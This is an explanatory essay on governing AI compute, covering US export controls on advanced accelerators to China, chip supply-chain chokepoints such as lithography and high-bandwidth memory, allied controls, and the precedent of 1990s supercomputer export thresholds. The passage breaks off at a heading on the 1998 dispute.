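# Compute as a governed resource: drawing a political line around leading-edge AI hardware

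## What is AI compute, and what does it mean to draw a political line around it?

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the hardware that supplies it. Nearly all of that hardware depends on specialised chips that few companies can design or make. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China, and it has revised the requirement several times since. When it updated the rule a year later, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), which writes and enforces export controls, justified it by saying that AI models trained on such chips can help a state design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

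To act on that worry, officials have to write rules that specify which chips are too powerful to sell freely and which buyers need permission to get them. Both choices are political, although the first looks like an engineering decision.

### What an accelerator does

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. The algorithm specifies which operations to perform on the data, and compute performs them. Most current AI uses neural networks, which store what they have learned as large tables of numbers called matrices. A neural network turns an input into an output mostly by multiplying the input by one matrix after another. Each matrix multiplication consists of a vast number of small multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another's results.

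An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly. An accelerator, or AI chip, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work at the same time. Most accelerators descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to draw images on screens. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, has added circuits for matrix arithmetic to its chips since 2017. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early circuit of this kind could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps.

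Chips also gain speed from shorter numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and the circuits that handle it take less space. (This is why the US legal score for a chip combines its speed with the length of the numbers it works on.)

An accelerator can't do arithmetic on data that hasn't arrived, so it sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can pass data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory can. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of the attached memory took more than three years to double. A government that wants to limit an accelerator can therefore restrict its arithmetic performance, its memory, or both.

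### Why one chip is never enough

Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations, a requirement that President Trump later revoked. Nvidia's H200, a chip that comes up repeatedly in the dispute with China, performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak. A single H200 would need about 10^11 seconds, or more than three thousand years, to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of them would need a little under four months, and longer in practice, because no cluster always runs at its peak. The chips must also constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters too.

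Running a finished model, known as inference, takes far less computation per request than training it, but there are a great many requests. Sastry and colleagues concluded in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, and they cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its own workload. A country short of accelerators can therefore train fewer large models and serve fewer people with the models it has.

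### From a design to a data centre

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design an accelerator with specialised software and send the files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for Nvidia's recent chips. The foundry builds the circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by projecting patterns onto it with light, depositing thin layers of material and etching parts of them away. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, describes chips as generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components. Accelerators are among the larger chips. Nvidia's had grown close to the largest area that the patterning equipment can expose at once, so from its Blackwell generation of 2024 onwards, the company joined separate pieces of silicon into one processor.

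Other firms make the memory. Packaging then places the processor and memory close together in one unit so that data can move between them at high speed. After testing, manufacturers mount the units in servers, and an operator installs thousands of these servers in a data centre with the power, cooling and networking to run them. The operator may use the servers itself or rent them out over a network, so a firm can train a large model on chips it has never owned or received.

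Governments can impose controls at almost any of these points. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that the United States has at various times restricted design software, manufacturing equipment, packaging tools, high-bandwidth memory and finished chips.

### How an export licence works

The basic instrument is the Commerce Control List, a catalogue in which each entry has a code and a technical description. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Listed items can still be sold legally, but for some destinations the exporter must apply to BIS for a licence, and BIS decides together with other agencies.

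The decision then depends heavily on officials' starting position. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to make an exception. In a "case-by-case review", they weigh the particular sale without a default answer. There is also a presumption of approval, which BIS adopted in 2023 for advanced chips bound for most other destinations that need a licence. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, what people call a prohibition is usually a licence requirement with a presumption of denial.

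The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The bureau expected about a hundred more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. But it could refuse every application without changing the rule, so the published text is a poor guide to how many chips will be exported.

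Some controls apply to the buyer instead of the product. The Entity List names companies and other bodies that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them even with many items that would otherwise not require one. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip-design company, has been on the list since 2019. A weakness of listing companies by name is that they can restructure. The Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei sold its phone business Honor in 2020, that BIS did not list Honor, and that Honor then resumed partnerships with American firms.

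Other controls cover whole countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. CSIS counted 24 of them in December 2024. The group includes China, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this includes Hong Kong. The rules name Macau separately. Since November 2023, sellers of advanced chips have also needed a licence to supply any firm that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the firm's data centre is. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

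### A chip made in Taiwan

The export rules described so far cover goods that leave the United States, but a foundry in Taiwan can make a chip and ship it directly to China. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending US export law to certain goods made abroad with US technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains several versions of the rule for different cases, most of which place an item under US jurisdiction only if it meets two tests. First, the item must be the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant where at least one essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. The second test concerns where the item is going, or to whom.

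Huawei shows how this works. The Chinese company used to buy chips that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made in Taiwan. In May 2020, the US Commerce Department restricted chipmakers anywhere in the world that use US technology from supplying Huawei, with a grace period until mid-September (Caixin Global, 2020). The rule applied to TSMC because it uses such technology, and no American firm had to be a party to the sale. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September 2020, and said in its annual report for 2022 that it did so to comply with the US licence requirement.

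The version of the rule that now covers Huawei depends on who the customer is and sets no minimum performance, so even a modest chip needs a licence if it meets the technology test. BIS wrote another version for AI chips, which applies only if the product also exceeds the performance limits on the control list. An accelerator from a Taiwanese foundry can therefore need a US licence to be shipped to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, while a simpler chip from the same factory does not.

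### The market's leading edge and the law's

"Leading edge" has two meanings in this debate, and conflating them causes much confusion. It can mean the best hardware on the market or, in law, any hardware that a government's definition places above its control line, the technical threshold at which a licence becomes necessary.

A legal threshold for AI hardware stays fixed until someone rewrites it, even as the best chips on the market improve. If the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured has held, the best accelerator of December 2026 is more than seven times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as the best one of October 2022, when the controls began. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau statement defending the H200 decision that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology."

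US export law still treats the H200 as leading-edge, though no large American developer would call it that today. The chip belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation of 2022, which was followed by Blackwell and then Rubin. In *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, 黃 (2026) observed that the H200 is now two generations behind the newest platform.

A fixed line becomes stricter over time because it covers more ordinary products. Sastry and colleagues point out that gaming chips, which the US rules try not to restrict, keep getting more powerful and could come to serve the purposes that the controls are meant to prevent. Officials then have to choose between restricting more harmless chips and allowing more chips that could serve those purposes.

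Chipmakers also design chips to stay under the line, so regulators partly shaped the products Nvidia sold in China. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, the company cut the speed of the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS redrew the line to cover those as well.

Changing the rules can also move the line very far in a day. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6-fold, and calculated that a change in US policy could shrink it to 3.54-fold. At the pace they measured for 16-bit arithmetic, hardware would take nearly four years to improve by the same factor.

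### What is above the line, and who may have it

A government that controls compute must decide which hardware to restrict and which countries, owners and users may have it. The first decision sets the control line, and the second sets the perimeter. The government can change either one without changing the other.

The 2020 Huawei measure was almost all perimeter, since it targeted a customer and paid little attention to how good the chips were. In January 2026 BIS again left the control line where it was, so exporters still needed a licence to send an H200 to China. BIS changed only the prospects of a narrow group of applicants. A Chinese company that wants H200s shipped from the United States to a site in China can now get case-by-case review. If the same company wants them for a data centre in Singapore, it faces a presumption of denial, as does an order shipped directly from Taiwan to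 China. The chip is identical in all three cases, so its performance can't explain the difference.

Mistakes in the threshold and the perimeter also call for different remedies. If the threshold is too high, dangerous hardware goes to China legally and openly, and the remedy is to lower the threshold. If the perimeter has gaps, chips may reach the same users through a subsidiary, a smuggler or a rented server even when the threshold is sound, and lowering it would do little to stop that.

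As of December 2026, the United States still requires a licence to export advanced accelerators to China and will consider applications for H200-class chips. Few if any are now going there under licence. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter ending 25 October and has since stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. In November, BIS extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

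## What makes AI hardware easier to control than data or algorithms?

To limit rivals' AI, US officials have concentrated on restricting chips rather than data, algorithms or engineers, and Sastry and colleagues explain in detail why that might be sensible. Data and algorithms are information, so once a research paper is online, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government faced this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that can't be downloaded, and while one user occupies a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it.

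Sastry and colleagues attribute four properties to compute. It is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating several steps. The researchers grade compute "high" on all four properties, and data and algorithms no higher than "medium" on any of them. These grades are their own judgements, so they are best read as a ranking.

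These properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs. It can also influence who gets compute, by subsidising university researchers or refusing chips to a rival, and enforce rules by withholding hardware from people who break them. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" calls these capacities visibility, allocation and enforcement. Export controls are mostly a form of allocation, although officials also learn from licence applications who wants to buy what.

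Controlling hardware works best before a model exists, because a single copy of a trained model runs on fairly little hardware, and thieves can steal it or its developer can publish it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI can't prevent the worst harms unless governments also watch how developers build it, and compute is the input they can watch most easily.

### Small clusters and rented chips

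How easily a data centre can be detected depends heavily on its size. Sastry and colleagues describe data centres that draw more than 100 megawatts, and cite an estimate that only about 140 such centres existed in 2023. But an important training run can use far less power. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the ten thousand that could perform 10^26 operations in about four months would need 7 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with the rest of the servers and the cooling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which averages only 150 kilowatts.

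A large electricity bill doesn't prove that anyone is training AI. Climate simulations and financial modelling also keep large computers busy, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would misclassify them as AI training. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. That figure comes from operators who weren't hiding anything, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads the work over several providers. Detection is therefore a reasonable hope for the very largest clusters, but much less so for a developer content to stay a few years behind the leading edge.

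Renting weakens excludability because a Chinese firm can use chips that nobody has shipped to it. But it also gives the chips' owner the power to cut off a customer at any time, which an exporter can't do with a chip it has sold. Renting therefore helps the government imposing controls if the owner knows who the customer is and has a legal duty to act. Ansari points out that customers can get around this by dividing the work among several providers, each of which sees only part of it.

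Compute's clearest advantage is that it can be counted. A chip has a published speed, whereas no official can say how much talent a country has to within a factor of two. Still, officials who know how many chips a developer owns can work out what it could have computed, but learn little about what it did compute. Ansari notes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

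These objections limit the argument but do not refute it. They also make concentrated supply more important, because a government that controls the factories has less need to find every data centre.

### Who makes the hardware

The table lists the leading suppliers at each step. The shares come from different years. Those for design and fabrication come from Sastry and colleagues and are old. The immersion lithography figures come from AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), and the coating figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The memory figures are Counterpoint Research estimates reported in Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026).

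| Step | Main suppliers | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 90% of data-centre GPUs (about 2023) |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States); Siemens EDA (German-owned, run from the United States) | Most of the market |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Immersion lithography | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | 98.7%; 1.3% (2024) |
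| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 89% (2022) |
| Leading-edge contract fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea) | About 90%; about 10% (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) | 50%; 33%; 18% (second quarter of 2026, rounded) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan); Amkor (United States) | TSMC leads in AI accelerators |

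A supplier with a high market share isn't necessarily hard to replace. Nvidia dominates chip design, yet Google took only about 15 months to design and deploy its first AI chip, and Chinese firms such as Huawei and Cambricon design accelerators too. Nvidia's more durable advantage is CUDA, the software that developers have used to program its chips for nearly two decades. The Chinese designers struggle mainly to find a factory to make their chips and to get enough memory.

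Design software is unusual in the chip supply chain because it is information, so it has the weaknesses that Sastry and colleagues find in algorithms. A chip designer can keep using an installed copy after the seller stops supporting it, but won't get the updates for each new manufacturing process. Chinese industry leaders still take the dependence seriously. According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), they named design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment in a journal article as the three main points of American pressure. That report and an earlier one from the same news service also describe their efforts to build up domestic equipment. The US government required licences for design software bound for China in May 2025 but dropped the requirement about five weeks later, so nobody has learned how long Chinese designers could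 manage without the software.

#### Lithography

Lithography projects circuit patterns onto the wafer, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and immersion models put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine must work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin.

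All of the most advanced AI chips contain circuits made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). ASML needed more than two decades to turn EUV into a product. Each machine has over 100,000 components, and the company relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine, which is how SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its "7 nanometre" chips. (Such node names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip.) The method is slow because every extra exposure takes machine time, and each one also adds a chance of error. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which a DUV-only 7 nm process needs about 19 masks for the most demanding layers, while a similar process with EUV needs about 10.

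#### Other factory tools

Tokyo Electron and American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in tools for deposition, etching and inspection, but their positions look easier to erode than ASML's. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, describes Chinese toolmakers as strong in etching and deposition. TrendForce reports that the Chinese memory maker YMTC, which bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 controls, is moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools.

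Some less prominent inputs may remain chokepoints for longer, such as photoresist, the light-sensitive film that records the pattern on the wafer. Four Japanese companies hold 72.5% of the market for the type used in advanced DUV machines, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the immersion grade. The chairman of Xuzhou B&C, a Chinese producer, thinks mass production of China's core advanced resists is five years away.

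#### Fabrication

TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm ones. Its rivals at the leading edge are Samsung and Intel. Neither could quickly take over Nvidia's orders, because a designer has to adapt a chip to each foundry's process. SMIC is much further behind. It has tried to make 5 nm chips, but its yield, the share of chips that work, is not yet viable.

Yield matters more for accelerators than for most chips because accelerators are so large, so a factory can do well making phone chips and still struggle with AI chips. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has a defect density of about 0.14, roughly double that of comparable TSMC processes. If this means defects per square centimetre, as it usually does, and defects fall at random, the chance that an SMIC chip of area *A* has none is e^(−0.14*A*). A phone chip of one square centimetre would have no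 defects 87% of the time at SMIC and 93% at TSMC, compared with 33% and 57% for an accelerator of eight square centimetres. Real yields are higher because designers rescue many flawed chips by switching off the damaged parts.

The Substrate's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts Chinese processor fabrication three to five years behind TSMC, which seems a little generous. TSMC was making 5 nm chips in 2020, and China's SMIC still has no viable 5 nm yield in mid-2026, so it is at least six years behind at that node. Without EUV, SMIC also can't simply follow TSMC's route a few years later.

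#### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory currently seems to be the chokepoint that affects Chinese accelerator makers most directly. Popa, summarising Reuters' reporting, writes that they can't get enough to raise output and that some pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two others raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose.

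China has enough ordinary memory but struggles to make memory that is dense and reliable enough to stack. CXMT, its largest producer of computers' working memory, is the fourth-largest in the world by revenue and may soon process nearly as many wafers as Micron. It has sent customers samples of HBM3E, a recent generation of stacked memory, and in October expected to begin limited production within two months. But only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, so it would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many parts to get the same number of good ones.

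Stacking helps explain how a moderate weakness becomes a large one. If one bad layer spoils a stack of eight, a process that gets each layer right 96% of the time produces 72% good stacks, while one that manages 84% produces 25%. CXMT's yield could therefore improve quickly if it got somewhat better at each layer.

In testing, CXMT's parts performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei was already shipping its own HBM from a source it hasn't named. The Substrate places CXMT three to four years behind the leaders. HBM looks like one of the major chokepoints more likely to weaken before 2030.

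Advanced packaging is probably an even weaker point of control. TSMC's packaging lines have at times limited how many accelerators Nvidia could sell, but China has a large packaging industry, and packaging patterns are coarse enough for Chinese lithography machines to print. The AI Futures Project notes that SMEE, China's oldest lithography firm, has found most of its customers in packaging.

### Can China make its own lithography machines?

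CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography "the most stubborn bottleneck" in Chinese chipmaking. Lithography also gets the most excited headlines. In July 2026, Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identified a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first domestic immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and twenty for 2027. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that tests in chip factories had begun.

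I think it would be more informative to compare those five with China's own purchases, since Aishengna doesn't have to supply the world. Commentators like to compare them with the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML expects to ship this year.

China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year, so twenty good ones a year would be a real contribution. But their quality is still uncertain. Reuters' source said that the machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's competing models. Each machine also needs a laser, photoresist and a coating machine, and China leads in none of these.

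The AI Futures Project's forecast uses ASML's history to estimate when China will make its own advanced lithography machines. One method adds the time the world industry needed to master a technology to the date when China began working on it. The other matches China's best current machine to an old ASML model and adds the years ASML took to advance from there. The methods give dates between 2032 and 2038 for immersion machines that make 7 nm chips on a commercial scale, and between 2037 and 2044 for EUV machines that make 5 nm chips.

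UBS, the Swiss bank, sounds more optimistic about China. TrendForce reports that UBS analysts expect high-volume production of immersion machines within two to five years. Both forecasts could be right, because a factory can make many immersion machines before any of them is good enough for 7 nm. The forecasts largely agree on EUV, since UBS thinks a Chinese machine is unlikely within a decade.

In 2025, engineers in China completed an EUV prototype using parts from older ASML machines. It produces light but has not yet produced a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though TrendForce describes 2030 as more realistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt light source; ASML's commercial sources deliver hundreds of watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the start-up's source three to five years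 from mass production. Korean specialists cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) said such announcements may be partly intended to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless.

A forecast based on one company's history is very uncertain. China could move faster than ASML did, because its engineers know which approach worked, have hired former ASML staff and have ample state money. AI may also speed up their research, though nobody can estimate well by how much. Other factors could slow them down. ASML could draw on the world's best optics and laser firms and test its machines with TSMC, while Chinese chipmakers have preferred to buy from ASML whenever they could. The best evidence of Chinese progress would be SMIC using Aishengna's machines for a large share of its ordinary production.

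### From market share to chokepoint

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains when a state can turn a position like ASML's into power. Global networks often grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that everyone else uses. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's examples include SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. US officials used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

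A state can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has laws and agencies that can compel the firm to act. For chips, the target arguably must also be unable to find a substitute before the pressure takes effect. ASML's EUV business easily meets this condition, but chip packaging may not.

Many of the hubs are abroad, which complicates control for the United States. It has direct authority over Nvidia, Micron, the design-software firms and the American toolmakers. The Netherlands has authority over ASML, Japan over Tokyo Electron and the resist makers, South Korea over SK Hynix and Samsung, and Taiwan over TSMC. If US officials bar an American toolmaker from selling to a Chinese factory and a Japanese competitor makes the sale instead, the American firm loses revenue with very little effect on the factory.

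### Why the United States needs its allies

The foreign direct product rule lets US officials partly get around this problem, because foreign suppliers depend on American technology. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer, an American firm it bought in 2013. BIS also used the rule in December 2024 to cover high-bandwidth memory made in South Korea. But the rule's reach depends on American parts that foreign suppliers could eventually design out, and on foreign officials being willing to share information and investigate evasion.

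Persuasion has produced substantial allied controls. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, at American urging, and restricted some DUV machines in 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its own controls that year, and Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted customers in 2025. The allied controls remain narrower than many in Congress want. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that country-wide controls had stopped only the most advanced equipment, while toolmakers kept selling China "vast quantities" of other highly capable machines.

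The MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would set allies a deadline instead of relying on persuasion. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines, after which the United States would enforce its own. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. The Dutch government called the bill's reach "unacceptable", as Stanciuc reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). By late November the cabinet was seeking help in Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*.

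In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the House's annual defence bill included the MATCH Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

The Dutch objection is partly about money, since ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%. It is also strategic, because a government has much less reason to properly enforce a control imposed on it than one it agreed to.

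### Restricting chips or the machines that make them

A ban on finished chips takes effect with the next shipment. When TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, Huawei had only its stockpile left. A ban on chipmaking machines works more slowly because the machines already installed keep producing chips. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so even a complete halt to sales might not slow them before 2029.

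Controls on chipmaking machines last longer than controls on chips. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a new accelerator will be about a tenth as fast as the best one on sale within five years, so a country denied chips for one year loses an advantage that would soon have faded anyway. A lithography machine stays useful for longer, and Chinese chipmakers still rely on an ASML model from 2015 for advanced work. Machines are also easier to track than accelerators, which a smuggler can carry in a suitcase, because they are few and enormous and usually need the manufacturer's engineers to install them.

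Controls on AI chips and controls on the machines that make them affect each other. If China can't buy Nvidia's chips, its AI companies have to order from Huawei, which then needs more chipmaking machines. A chip ban alone therefore gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and leaves them able to buy the machines to supply it. Banning only the machines would leave China's AI companies well supplied with chips for as long as American officials allowed the sales.

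IO+ estimates, without giving a source, that yields in Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing their machines. That would be much faster than waiting for stockpiled machines to run out. Former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink has said that the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with American spare parts that fall under export controls. If Congress ends the remaining servicing, Chinese chipmakers will have a strong reason to accept Aishengna's machines, even if they are worse.

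## What happened when governments controlled supercomputers?

The United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers for decades before they restricted AI chips. From 1991 they used a performance score to decide which computers the rules covered. US law now uses a similar score, which makes those earlier rules the closest precedent for today's controls.

In 1949 the Western allies founded CoCom, a committee that kept a common list of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and could stop a member from making a sale. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every American computer bound for a communist country needed official approval. Then manufacturers began selling personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department stopped controlling early models such as IBM's PC-XT. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University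 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, judged that the Cold War controls on powerful machines had worked "beyond reasonable expectations". They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used such a machine.

By the early 1980s Japanese firms could also build supercomputers, so in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their exports. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. Buyers had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance and audits of the computer's activity. The governments never published the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary.

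### A score and four tiers

In 1991 the two governments replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Any machine that reached it counted as a supercomputer. CoCom had introduced the measure, called composite theoretical performance, the year before. Officials calculated it from the hardware's specifications, without running a program, by taking the number of operations the arithmetic units could perform each second at their peak and adjusting for the length of the numbers they handled.

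That limit soon covered desk-side workstations. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, whose machines had produced the special effects for *Jurassic Park*, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration wanted to raise it to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would not agree to more than 1,500.

In January 1996 the administration made the threshold depend on the buyer's country. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) sets out the four tiers:

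- Tier 1 had 28 countries, including Japan, Canada and those of Western Europe, which could buy any computer without a licence.
- Tier 2 had 106 countries, such as South Korea and Brazil, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers and weapons programmes above 2,000.
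- Tier 4 was a near-total embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea.

Exporters had to work out for themselves whether a customer in China was civilian or military, often without intelligence that only the government had. US officials returned to the idea of country tiers in January 2025, this time for AI chips.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the later increases. The table pairs each threshold with an ordinary machine that reached it or came close. The ratings come from that report, GAO, and testimony in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). The first two thresholds define a supercomputer, and the rest are the limits for civilian buyers in tier 3.

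| Agreed or announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Pentium II desktop of 1998: 408 |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | Single chips selling in the tens of thousands by August 1998: 1,800 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | New desktops of 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Server with two or three Itanium chips |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Server with about four Itanium chips |
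| August 2000 | 28,000 | Server with about five Itanium chips |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Server with about fifteen Itanium chips |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Server with 32 Itanium chips, a popular configuration: 190,000 |

Itanium was Intel's new server processor, and the figures for smaller chip counts are simply scaled down from the 32-chip machine. Over the whole period, the threshold doubled about every 13 months. It rose faster than processors improved, partly because manufacturers were also putting more of them into each computer.

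### Where a threshold can sit

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wanted officials to derive the threshold from evidence instead of bargaining over it. They argued that the controls rested on three premises: some important security problems can be solved only with powerful computers, some hostile countries have the skill to use the solutions, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. There is no reason for controls unless the first two premises hold, and no way to enforce them unless the third does.

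The lowest workable threshold, *L*, follows from what is already out of reach:

*L* = max(*U*, *F*)

Here *U* is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments can't realistically control, and *F* is the performance of the best computer that countries of concern already have. To estimate *U*, the researchers looked at a machine's size and price, the number of units sold, the number of dealers selling it, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. They allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. A threshold below *L* costs exporters money while stopping very little.

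The upper limit, *A*, depends on the applications. For each one, the researchers asked the engineers who did the work what the smallest adequate computer would be. The answer often depends on how soon the result is needed, because a broken code may be worthless after a day and a missile warning after a few seconds. *A* is the lowest of these requirements that still lies above *L*, and a threshold higher than *A* would leave computers adequate for that application uncontrolled. A sensible threshold *T* therefore satisfies *L* ≤ *T* < *A*. A government that also cares about sales might set it somewhat higher if that opens a large market and gives up control over only a few applications.

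*L* keeps rising, while better algorithms tend to reduce the computing power a given task needs, so ordinary computers can eventually do it. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, which by 1995 was far below any level governments could hope to control.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put *L* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found one group of military research applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another of operational applications, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. This left a narrow range for setting a threshold. They also expected *L* to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By this forecast, ordinary computers would pass the starting points of both groups within five years, and the controls would then depend on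 whatever more demanding applications remained or emerged. They recommended a review at least every twelve months.

### The dispute of 1998

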